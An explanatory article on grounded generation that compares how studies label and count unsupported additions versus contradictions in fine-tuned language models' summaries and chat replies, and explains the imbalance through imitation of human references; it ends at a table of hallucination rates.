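# Why fine-tuned language models add unsupported content to a source document more often than they contradict it

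## What is the difference between adding to a source and contradicting it?

In grounded generation, a language model writes text whose content should come from a given source document. For example, it might summarize a news article, answer a question from a web page, or use an encyclopedia passage to reply in a chat. The results are fluent but can contain two kinds of error. An unsupported addition is a detail that the source neither supports nor rules out. A contradiction is a statement that cannot be true if the source is true. Researchers commonly call both "hallucination".

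Studies of models from 2020 to 2022 found many more additions than contradictions. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark of machine-written dialogue replies. Roughly a third of the replies were labelled "hallucination" and fewer than one in a hundred were labelled "contradiction". The significance of that gap depends on what the labels mean, which varies from study to study.

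### Writing from a source

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learns general language skills in pretraining, when developers adjust its parameters until it predicts a very large collection of text well.

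For grounded generation, the source goes into the input ahead of the output. With x for the source and y₁, …, y_T for the words of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor depends on the source and also on the words already written.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. Here, each example pairs a source with a reference, a text that a person wrote for that source. Training raises the probability of the reference, word by word, given the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the source. It rewards matching the reference, whatever the reference contains.

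This research often uses two datasets. XSum pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with a one-sentence summary, which is the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for the article. Wizard of Wikipedia is a collection of chats in which one participant, the "wizard", reads Wikipedia passages, selects a sentence or two as evidence and writes a reply. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5 on these chats, with the selected evidence and the previous turn as input.

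Newer systems are often not fine-tuned for the particular task. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) instructed general chat models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 to answer strictly from three retrieved passages. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests long answers to requests about a document in the prompt. The same errors are possible in both settings.

### Supported, contradicted, or neither

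The clearest definitions come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives three relations: entailment, if a reader can infer the hypothesis from the premise; contradiction, if a reader can infer the hypothesis's negation; and neutral, in all other cases. When a model writes from a source document, the source is the premise and each claim in the output is a hypothesis.

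This source sentence is adapted from the BEGIN data: "New York City consists of five boroughs, which merged into a single city in 1898." Here are five possible replies to it.

- "The five boroughs have formed one city since 1898." The source entails this, so the reply is supported.
- "Brooklyn has more residents than any other borough." This is true, but the source has no population figures. It is an unsupported addition.
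- "Staten Island has more residents than any other borough." This is false, and it is still only an unsupported addition, because nothing in the source rules it out.
- "The boroughs merged in 1925." This is a contradiction.
- "New York is quite a place." This is too vague to check against anything.

In NLI terms, the second, third and fifth replies are all neutral. In a real example, a fine-tuned GPT-2 was given the fuller version of this passage and generated the claims that New York has over 46,000 large metropolitan areas and is the most populous state in the country. Both claims are false, but they are still neutral because the passage on the boroughs neither supports nor contradicts them.

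A reply usually makes several claims, and it counts as supported only if the source supports every one of them. The same reply can contain both an addition and a contradiction.

Whether a claim counts as supported, added or contradicted also depends on what the reader may assume. Under the guidelines for the first textual entailment challenge, reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use common background knowledge, such as that a country's president is also a citizen of it. The workers who wrote sentence pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) used a different standard, supplying captions that were definitely true of a photo, might be true, or were definitely false. A recipe example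 from the data of Niu and colleagues falls somewhere between these standards. The source tells the cook to stir in onions, and the model wrote "cooked onions". A lenient reader would accept that, but the annotators marked it as unsupported. In the extreme case, a reader who could draw on everything known about the world would find every true claim supported and every false one contradicted, so the neutral class would be empty.

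Whether a claim adds to a source or contradicts it also depends on whether the source is assumed to be complete. Suppose a restaurant's data record lists takeout, and a model writes that the restaurant offers takeout and delivery. The delivery claim is false if the record lists every service, but unknown if the record may have gaps. Niu and colleagues assume there may be gaps, so they treat the claim as an addition. They also count it as an addition when a model turns "no information" in an empty field into "no". In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make the opposite assumption in a summarization example, treating the article as a complete and authoritative account of the events. Under that assumption, any invented event would contradict the article. Their definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, so without the assumption an unsupported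 addition would be "unknown" and would not count as a hallucination.

### Three labelling schemes

The first version of BEGIN had five labels: entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic and generic. The last three divide up NLI's neutral class. Generic covers vague replies such as "New York is quite a place", off-topic covers replies about something else, and hallucination covers the remaining unsupported replies, including any with personal experiences or opinions. If a chatbot mentions its long experience of cheering for its team at the Olympics, the reply counts as hallucination, even though a person in the same role might well write it.

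Raters answered questions about each reply on a five-point scale, and Dziri and colleagues used the answers to assign one of five labels. They checked the labels in a fixed order and stopped at the first that fitted, starting with generic and off-topic. They then labeled a reply as hallucination if it had personal content or scored 3 or less on whether the document supported all of its information. They labeled a remaining reply as contradiction if it scored 3 or more on whether its information partially or fully contradicted the document.

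Taken literally, this order leaves almost no replies in the contradiction class. A reply that the evidence contradicts is also not fully supported by it, so the procedure should label it "hallucination" and stop before reaching the contradiction score. The procedure used in practice may have differed from the published description, which contains a slip (it gives the wrong question number for personal content). Even so, the benchmark's contradiction count may not include every reply that conflicted with its evidence. The later version of BEGIN merged hallucination, contradiction and off-topic into a single "not attributable" category because the boundaries between them proved hard to define and annotate in a pilot.

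Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or concepts from the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader cannot infer from it. An intrinsic hallucination need not contradict the document, as their own example shows. In the source article, Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, Sadiq Khan is his likely Labour rival, and the current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down after two terms. One model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article. Khan had not held the post before Johnson, but nothing in the article rules that out. In NLI terms the claim is therefore neutral, an unsupported addition that combines terms from the article.

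An extrinsic hallucination can also contradict the document. Another model wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name is not in the document, but the document gives the man's first name as Zac, so most readers would call "Nigel" a contradiction. The share of intrinsic hallucinations in a set of summaries can therefore be higher or lower than the share of contradictions.

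*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines them more strictly. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. These definitions are much closer to NLI, but they reclassify some errors. For example, the survey counts a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the date in the source is 2019, as an intrinsic hallucination. By the reasoning applied to "Nigel", the error would be extrinsic because 2021 does not come from the source.

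Niu and colleagues asked annotators to mark spans within a response as either "conflict" or "baseless information", each of them evident or subtle. Baseless information is close to unsupported addition. For example, one response said a happy hour ran "from 4 pm to 7 pm" when the source only praised the happy hour. Conflict includes more than contradiction. Some conflicts are plain contradictions, such as saying a restaurant "takes reservations" when its record lists reservations as false. But a subtle conflict only has to shift the meaning. One reviewer had trouble finding a table because the restaurant was always crowded, and the model wrote that the restaurant was in a crowded area. The annotators marked this as a subtle conflict, though the area may well be crowded too.

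The table lines the schemes up as far as their definitions allow.

| Content of the output | NLI | Dziri and colleagues, first BEGIN | Maynez and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | Entailment | Entailment | Faithful | No marked span |
| New material, neither supported nor ruled out | Neutral | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Baseless |
| Source's own terms recombined, neither supported nor ruled out | Neutral | Hallucination | Intrinsic | Baseless, or subtle conflict if the meaning shifts |
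| Ruled out by the source | Contradiction | Contradiction, or hallucination if the printed order holds | Intrinsic, or extrinsic if the wrong detail comes from outside | Conflict |
| About another subject | Neutral | Off-topic | Extrinsic | Baseless |
| Too vague to check | Neutral | Generic | No separate label | No separate label |

### Faithful and factual

None of these relations depends on what is true in the world. Text is faithful if the source fully supports it, and factual if it is true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model is asked where Holmes lives and answers that he is a fictional character with no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the passage. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical context that dates the founding of Google to 2001. A model that repeats this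 date is faithful to the context but wrong, and correcting it to 1998 would make the answer unfaithful.

Additions can also be true. The article on the mayoral race never gives the year, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly included "2016". Even an intrinsic hallucination can be true. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them.

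Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if it improves the summary, since human summarizers also draw on background knowledge. Niu and colleagues still label it a hallucination, because models often get detailed facts wrong and their stored knowledge goes out of date, but they separately mark spans that may be true so that others can exclude them. Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance is higher in open-ended chat than in summarization. The dispute is about how much harm an addition does. True and false additions are equally unsupported, so both belong in a count of how often models go beyond the source.

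### "Extrinsic" changes its meaning

In the work described so far, "extrinsic" refers to the source document. That usage became awkward once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark co-written by the lead author of the 2022 survey, redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, including content that the input merely fails to support.

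The label for one of the survey's examples depends on which definition is used. The source says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have started. The summary says that China has started clinical trials. The 2022 survey labels this extrinsic. It is intrinsic under the *HalluLens* definition of intrinsic, because the input does not support it. That label is arguable, though, because the paper's definition of extrinsic refers to content that the input can neither support nor refute. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones as those that contradict the training data or external reality. The sentence is neither kind under these definitions, because China had started trials.

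Usage has not settled since. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the training-data definition, while *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey published two months later, keeps the older one. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also keep the older definition in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, and note that the literature uses both words in different ways. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) follow *HalluLens* and classify all of RAGTruth as intrinsic hallucination, including baseless information. They warn that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

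So a recent paper that reports mostly intrinsic errors in summaries may be describing the same behaviour as an older one that reported mostly extrinsic errors. The extrinsic scores in *HalluLens* don't measure additions to a source, because its extrinsic tasks supply no source document. They ask models to recall information from Wikipedia or to decline to answer questions about things that do not exist.

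## How often do fine-tuned models add, and how often do they contradict?

The largest margin of additions over contradictions comes from the first version of BEGIN, which Dziri and colleagues released in April 2021. They gathered human labels for 8,113 replies that their fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 models wrote in Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. They built the set to test automatic checkers, so the error rates are a by-product. Three studies from 2020 and 2021 also sorted errors in news summaries by type. The margin was much smaller on one news dataset, and it disappeared under one labelling scheme. Additions were the rarer error on another dataset.

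### The BEGIN counts

Dziri and colleagues gave label shares for the development set, which is about a tenth of the data.

| Label | Share | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.6% | 281 |
| Hallucination | 32.2% | 269 |
| Generic | 27.5% | 230 |
| Off-topic | 6.1% | 51 |
| Contradiction | 0.6% | 5 |

The right-hand column is a reconstruction. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checkers across eleven datasets, lists 836 examples for BEGIN, and the five percentages correspond to whole numbers of replies that total 836.

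Dziri and colleagues inferred from these shares that fine-tuned models tend to add information rather than contradict their evidence. There were about 54 hallucinations for every contradiction. Counting off-topic replies, which also add unsupported material, raises the ratio to 64 to 1. Generic replies avoid both errors because they make no specific claims. The evidence supported a little under half of the 606 replies that did make such claims.

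*TRUE* reports that the team split the models' replies into sentences and that raters labelled each sentence separately, so the counts are of sentences rather than whole replies. A reply with an addition in its first sentence and a contradiction in its second would therefore add one to each count. A single sentence that contains both is harder to count.

Five contradictions is also a small count. If the 836 replies are a random sample of what these models write, the usual 95% interval for the contradiction rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.4%, and the ratio of additions to contradictions could be anywhere from about 23 to 1 to about 170 to 1. Additions far outnumber contradictions even at the low end of that range, and sampling error is not the main reason to doubt the figure.

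### Why the 0.6% may be too low

Under the published labelling order, a reply could count as a contradiction only if it had first passed as fully supported by its evidence. A contradictory reply should almost never pass that step, so this procedure would produce a count close to zero whether the models contradicted their evidence often or never.

If the team used a different order in practice, 0.6% may be a fair count. But the figure is consistent with both readings, so to tell which is right, someone would have to reread the 269 replies labelled hallucination and look for contradictions.

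One reply in the 2022 version of the benchmark both adds to its source and contradicts it. The model's source included the facts that Ringo Starr had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and that *Pokémon* had over 750 episodes. The model replied that *Pokémon* appeared on television in 1952, that Ringo Starr created it, and that it had 100 episodes in total. The date is an addition, the claim about Starr recombines terms from the source, and the episode count directly contradicts the source. Under the 2021 procedure, the whole reply would count as a hallucination if it were a single sentence, because the source does not fully support it.

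The next table shows how much the ratio depends on hidden cases like this by reclassifying a given share of the hallucinations as contradictions and leaving the rest as additions.

| Share of hallucinations that also contradict | Additions only | Contradictions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 0.6% | 54 to 1 |
| 5% | 30.6% | 2.2% | 14 to 1 |
| 10% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 8 to 1 |
| 20% | 25.8% | 7.0% | 4 to 1 |
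| 49% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 1 to 1 |

The size of the imbalance is therefore very sensitive to how many hallucinations also contradict the evidence. If one in ten does, most of the 54-to-1 ratio disappears. Hallucinations would still be the more common error, though, unless about half of them contained a contradiction.

The hallucination count also includes opinions and personal experiences, which most readers would not call factual errors. The shares above do not show how many of the 269 hallucinations were of this kind, but if a third were, the ratio of factual additions to contradictions would be about 36 to 1.

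Agreement between the raters was also only about 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With so few contradictions, changing a handful of judgments could double the count or remove most of it.

Dziri and colleagues dealt with these problems in 2022 by dropping the distinction, which left three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. They also enlarged the benchmark to 12,288 responses from four systems, each trained on three collections of conversations. The new collections were CMU-DoG, in which people chat about films, and TopicalChat, in which they chat about a range of subjects using facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and the news. Three annotators judged each response, and the majority decided its label.

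Agreement rose to 0.7. Merging the labels probably helped, but the team had also trained its annotators on two practice batches of about 100 examples, graded their answers and explained their mistakes. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

In the enlarged set, 70.1% of responses were not attributable, 23.5% were fully attributable and 6.4% were generic. The unattributable share is much higher than in 2021, when the three merged labels totalled 38.9%. Part of the difference comes from the new material, since models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia produced fewer unattributable responses than models trained on the other two collections. The rate also varied by system, and was lowest, at 30.8%, for CTRL-Dialog, a version of T5 with added control signals that steer it towards its evidence. These figures are a better guide than the 2021 ones to how often such models go wrong, but they no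 longer separate adding from contradicting.

### Summaries of BBC articles

For summarization, the main evidence from the period is the study by Maynez and colleagues. They drew 500 random articles from the XSum test set and assessed one-sentence summaries from four systems, along with the journalists' own. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, and TConvS2S is a convolutional network. TranS2S and BertS2S are Transformers, the design behind current language models. Only BertS2S started from pretrained parameters, so it is strictly the only fine-tuned model of the four. The team also fine-tuned a GPT model but left it out of the human assessment after it did badly on automatic measures.

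Three trained annotators read each article with its summary. They marked every span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic (a misuse of the article's own material) or extrinsic (material from outside the article). A summary counted towards an error type only if there was at least one word to which all three annotators had given that label.

By this measure, between 63.3% and 71.5% of each system's summaries had an extrinsic error, and between 16.9% and 19.9% had an intrinsic one. The ratio was between 3 and 4 to 1 for every system. BertS2S, at 64.1% and 16.9%, had similar rates to the three systems without pretraining, so pretraining does not seem necessary for the imbalance. The imbalance was even larger in the journalists' summaries.

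Annotators agreed more than they did in the first version of BEGIN, with agreement ranging from 0.67 to 0.73 on whether a word was faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. They had completed two pilot rounds, and marking words in a single sentence may also be easier than scoring a chat reply on several scales.

Requiring all three annotators to agree makes the error rates conservative. Under this rule, between 21% and 27% of each system's summaries count as faithful. When *TRUE* took a majority vote on the same judgments, only 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries counted as consistent with their articles. The rule may also affect the ratio, if annotators agree more readily about one type of error than the other. Counting every span that any annotator marked gives 6,056 extrinsic and 2,262 intrinsic spans across the four systems, or 2.7 to 1.

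Some summaries had both kinds of error. For PtGen, 63.3% of summaries had an extrinsic error, 19.9% had an intrinsic one and 75.3% had at least one, so about 8% had both. By the same calculation, the share with both was also about 8% for TranS2S and BertS2S, and about 11% for TConvS2S.

This overlap helps with the BEGIN problem because it shows how allowing only one label per output can change a count. If Maynez and colleagues had given each summary one label and checked for extrinsic errors first, the intrinsic share would have fallen from 17–20% to 7–12%, and the ratio of extrinsic to intrinsic errors would have risen to between 5 and 10 to 1, with no change in the summaries.

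Between 12% and 15% of the summaries with an extrinsic error also had an intrinsic one. If the responses labeled as hallucinations in BEGIN contained contradictions at a similar rate, the true ratio there would be between 5 to 1 and 7 to 1. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and an intrinsic error is not always a contradiction, but it suggests that the 10% row of the table is a reasonable guess.

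Most of the extrinsic material was false as well as unsupported. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true. For BertS2S, 64.1% of all summaries had an extrinsic error, and the annotators unanimously judged the extrinsic material true in 6.6% of all summaries, or about one in ten of those affected. For PtGen, it was about one in thirty. Pretraining seems to have made the additions somewhat more accurate but not much rarer.

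None of this measures contradictions directly. Maynez and colleagues ran an NLI classifier over the summaries, and it marked 20% to 33% of each system's output as contradicting the article and 34% to 40% as neutral (neither supported nor contradicted). At face value, neutral summaries outnumber contradictory ones by less than 2 to 1. But the classifier also marked 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradictory, which is hard to believe. It had been trained on pairs of single sentences, but here it had to compare a sentence with a whole article. Its figures are weak evidence about the true ratio, though they show how much the answer can depend on the method.

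### The same systems under a different scheme

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, provide a useful check, because their XSum summaries came from the same four systems and they took the outputs from the earlier study. They used 250 articles, with three crowd workers for each summary, and replaced intrinsic and extrinsic with a list of seven errors. Four of the seven account for nearly all the errors on XSum:

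- A relation error gets the action or relationship wrong. The source says that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, and the summary says that it rejected one.
- An entity error gets a participant wrong, such as naming the COVID-19 vaccine as the one approved.
- A circumstance error gets the time, place or manner wrong, such as giving 2014 as the year of approval instead of 2019.
- An out-of-article error brings in information that the article does not contain. Pagnoni and colleagues equate this with extrinsic hallucination.

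The remaining three are grammatical errors that destroy the meaning, pronouns that refer to the wrong thing or to nothing, and false links between statements.

The table compares the two sets of labels. Percentages are of all summaries in the 2020 columns, but only of summaries with errors in the 2021 columns, which were between 84% and 97% of the total. The last column adds up the relation, entity and circumstance errors, so a summary with two of them can count twice.

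| System | Extrinsic (2020) | Intrinsic (2020) | Out of article (2021) | Relation, entity or circumstance (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 63.3% | 19.9% | 34% | 55% |
| TConvS2S | 71.5% | 17.7% | 45% | 52% |
| TranS2S | 68.1% | 19.1% | 44% | 57% |
| BertS2S | 64.1% | 16.9% | 38% | 58% |

Out-of-article errors were still the largest single category for every system, but the three categories for misreporting the article's content outnumbered them combined. A reader would conclude from the 2020 labels alone that these systems mostly add content, but could fairly conclude from the 2021 labels alone that they mostly misreport the article.

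The most likely explanation is that Maynez and colleagues classified errors by where the wrong material came from, while the FRANK scheme mostly classifies them by which part of the statement is wrong. Maynez and colleagues call "Nigel Goldsmith" extrinsic, but it also names the wrong participant, so it fits FRANK's definition of an entity error. An annotator could also defend labelling it an out-of-article error, which FRANK defines to include entities that the article does not mention.

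The annotators' disagreements fit this explanation. Pagnoni and colleagues found that when two annotators chose a relation error or a circumstance error and the third disagreed, the third often chose "out of article". They interpret this as disagreement about whether an article gives enough information to verify a relation. Agreement was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. For sentences that all three annotators had rejected, agreement on the type of error was 0.39, about as low as in the first BEGIN.

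Some errors are both additions and contradictions, such as a wrong name or date in place of the one in the source. Under a scheme based on origin, these count as additions. Under the FRANK scheme, they can count as misreported content, but the same categories also include claims that the article merely fails to confirm. The 2020 intrinsic rates therefore probably miss some contradictions, and the combined 2021 column probably includes errors that are not contradictions. The true share of contradictions on XSum may well lie between the two, so additions could be anywhere from a clear majority to about as common as contradictions.

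Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, used the intrinsic and extrinsic labels again, this time on a stronger model. They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained Transformer, on XSum and annotated 100 of its summaries by hand. Of the errors they found, 60% were extrinsic and 40% were intrinsic.

In later tests of BART models, summaries of an article about Dilma Rousseff's removal as president of Brazil included both additions and contradictions. One summary put the presidential palace in "the capital, brussels", a city that the article never mentions. Another had Rousseff leaving home "hours after being sworn in for a second term". In the article, her vice-president takes office hours after the vote to remove her, so the model had attached an event from the article to the wrong person.

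The lower ratio could mean that BART made fewer additions relative to its misreadings than the older systems did. It could also come from the annotation. The two authors did the labelling themselves, counted errors instead of summaries, and did not require unanimity. On 50 summaries that both annotated, they agreed on which spans were errors 74% of the time. When both marked the same span, they agreed on its category 84% of the time. The fairest comparison is with the 2020 span count, which gave 2.7 to 1. With 100 summaries from one model, the remaining gap is not strong evidence of a trend.

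### A dataset where additions are the rarer error

XSum is an unusual dataset, and results from it do not carry over to summarization in general. Each XSum summary is a single, newly written introductory sentence, whereas summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, the other standard news dataset of the period, are about three sentences long and share much of their wording with the article.

Pagnoni and colleagues annotated summaries from five systems on this dataset, again for 250 articles. Out-of-article errors appeared in 4% to 17% of the summaries with errors, compared with 34% to 45% on XSum. Entity errors were more common than out-of-article errors for all five systems, appearing in 25% to 56% of the summaries with errors. Pronoun errors, which rarely occur in one-sentence summaries, appeared in 15% to 39%.

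Errors were also less common in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Across all systems, 43% had at least one error, compared with 92% on XSum, even though the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were longer and so had more room for errors. For the two pretrained systems, BART and BertSum, the CNN/Daily Mail rate was about a quarter.

Goyal and Durrett found the same pattern when they annotated 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from a collection covering ten models. They found errors in 14% of the summaries, and most of the errors were intrinsic. Extrinsic errors were rare, especially in newer systems such as PEGASUS. Many of the intrinsic errors came from shortening a sentence or joining two together. One summary placed two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The sample is small, but the result agrees with that of the larger FRANK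 set, which used different annotators and categories.

PtGen allows the closest comparison between the two datasets because Pagnoni and colleagues included a version trained on each. Multiplying the share of summaries with errors by the share of those with a given error type gives that type's approximate rate across all summaries. Out-of-article errors, which add outside material, appeared in about 33% of PtGen's XSum summaries and about 1% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Relation, entity and circumstance errors, which misreport the article's content, together appeared in about 53% and 13%, respectively. Outside material was therefore about thirty times as common in the XSum summaries, while misreported content was about four times as common.

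The design was the same in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from the data and from how the model learned to use it. Pagnoni and colleagues point to copying as a reason. On CNN/Daily Mail, PtGen reproduces large portions of the article, often whole sentences. A summary made of copied sentences has little room for outside material, though a bad cut can still leave a pronoun referring to the wrong person.

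## What do the training texts teach the model?

PtGen probably learned to add outside material from the XSum references. These references contain things their sources do not support, a problem researchers call source-reference divergence. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists it among the main reasons for extrinsic hallucination. The idea is that people often add to a source but rarely contradict it, and a model trained to imitate them does the same.

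### Imitating the references

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to minimise its log loss, also called cross-entropy:

L(p̂) = −E[log p̂(y | x)]

Here p̂ is the model, y is the reference for source x, and E is the average over all such pairs. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, start from the fact that this loss has two parts:

L(p̂) = KL(p_ref ‖ p̂) + H(p_ref)

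Training cannot change the second part, the entropy H, because it depends only on how varied the references are. The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the distribution of references, p_ref. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore gives each text the probability that a person would write it for that source.

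Such a model also adds unsupported content as often as people do. Suppose that a share r of the references for some kind of source contain an addition, and that the model gives a total probability q to texts that contain one. The choice between adding and not adding contributes this much to the loss:

−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when the model's rate of additions, q, equals the rate in the references, r. If 73% of references contain an addition, a model that adds 73% of the time has a loss of about 0.58 on this choice. A model that adds 1% of the time has a loss of about 3.4, and a model that never adds has an infinite loss. The same calculation applies to contradictions. If 1% of references contradict their sources, the model with the lowest loss contradicts its source 1% of the time.

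The model learns to add details about as often as people do, but it can't get them right as often. Kang and Hashimoto give an example from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the openings of news articles with their headlines. One headline dates a Microsoft software release to Thursday, which the journalist knew but the text given to the model doesn't mention. If all five working days are equally likely, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one in five. It will then name a day as often as journalists do, and usually the wrong one. This may be why most of the XSum models' additions were false, although the journalists' own additions were presumably true.

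The derivation assumes that the model fits the references perfectly and that text is sampled directly from the model's probabilities. Neither is quite true. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the effect of a poor fit by fitting a bell curve to data in two separate clusters. The curve with the lowest log loss peaks between the clusters, where there is little data. Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, but the example shows how imperfect imitation can produce errors that don't appear in the training data.

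### Why people add but seldom contradict

A journalist who writes the opening sentence of an article knows more about the story than the article contains. Readers see that sentence first, so it can introduce facts that the rest of the article never repeats. XSum removes the sentence from the article and uses it as the summary, which leaves those facts without support in the source document.

The additions in Wizard of Wikipedia come from how people converse. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) observe in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* that people naturally embellish and personalise a chat even when they are discussing a document. Sometimes they have little choice, because the other person asks something the document doesn't answer. In one conversation, a participant who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard's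 source only defines surfing, and the wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf".

To contradict a source, a writer has to misread it, make a slip or disagree with it, and most people writing from a news story or an encyclopedia passage have no reason to disagree. It is therefore plausible that people rarely contradict their sources, but there is little direct evidence, and some of it suggests otherwise. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) describes a collection of paraphrases in which the writers changed about 10% of the values they were supposed to express and dropped about 5%. In the paper's own restaurant data, one worker placed a riverside coffee shop in the city centre. Careless workers turning records into sentences may contradict their sources more often than journalists do.

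### How much the references add

Several teams have checked references against their sources. The table gives the share of references with content that the source does not support.

| Dataset | What people wrote | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | Opening sentences of BBC articles | 73.1% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, expert labels | Chat replies from Wikipedia passages | 62.0% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, crowd labels | The same | 74.4% |
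| CMU-DoG | Chat about films | 66.5% |
| TopicalChat | Chat about a range of subjects | 63.9% |
| OpenDialKG | Chat based on a graph of facts | 54.8% |
| Gigaword | News titles | 35% |

The XSum figure is the extrinsic rate reported by Maynez and colleagues, who found intrinsic errors in only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries. That 7.4% includes harmless cases such as "President Obama", so the rate of real contradictions is probably lower.

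The figures for the first three chat datasets come from *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022). Two linguists labelled 200 Wizard of Wikipedia replies and found that 19.7% were entirely hallucinated and 42.3% mixed hallucinated with supported content. Crowd workers then labelled 4,000 replies and reached the higher figure. The linguists agreed with each other more closely (0.89, against 0.75 for the crowd workers), so their figure may be more reliable despite the smaller sample. A later audit of the same dataset, described below, found 71.4%.

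These chat audits have no label for contradictions, so a reply that contradicted the source would also count as hallucinated. They show that people very often go beyond the source, but not how often they contradict it. Of the datasets in the table, only XSum has separate figures for the two kinds of error.

Many of the additions are also opinions, feelings or personal experiences rather than claims about the subject. These disclosures made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in the Wizard of Wikipedia references, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. If the Wizard of Wikipedia share also held for the model replies in BEGIN, the ratio of factual additions to contradictions there would be about 26 to 1.

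The OpenDialKG figure, from *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021), counts only replies that name people, films or other entities found neither in the conversation nor among the directly linked facts in the graph. The paper offers this count as a partial explanation for why a model trained on this data made mostly extrinsic errors.

### Models compared with their data

If models only imitated their reference summaries, their error rates would be similar to those of the references. On XSum, this is roughly true of additions (extrinsic errors) but not of misreadings (intrinsic errors). BertS2S had an extrinsic error in 64.1% of its summaries, compared with 73.1% of the journalists' references, and an intrinsic error in 16.9%, compared with 7.4%. Maynez and colleagues found that all four systems differed significantly from the journalists on intrinsic errors, but only BertS2S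 and PtGen did on extrinsic errors.

Imitation of the references can therefore explain how often these models add unsupported content, but not how often they misread the document. Copying the references' intrinsic errors at the same rate would explain less than half of those BertS2S makes. Maynez and colleagues attribute the rest to weak understanding of the document as a whole.

Extrinsic errors outnumber intrinsic ones by about 10 to 1 in the journalists' summaries, but by less than 4 to 1 in BertS2S's. On this dataset, training on the journalists' summaries makes the model more likely to add unsupported content, and the model's own errors in representing the source lower the ratio.

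In the chat datasets, some models added more unsupported content than their references did. Dziri and colleagues had the same two linguists label about 200 replies from each of three fine-tuned models. One of these, DoHA, is based on BART and attends to the source and the conversation separately. Another, CTRL, is a version of GPT-2 with control tokens, which are explained below.

| Dataset | References | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
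|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

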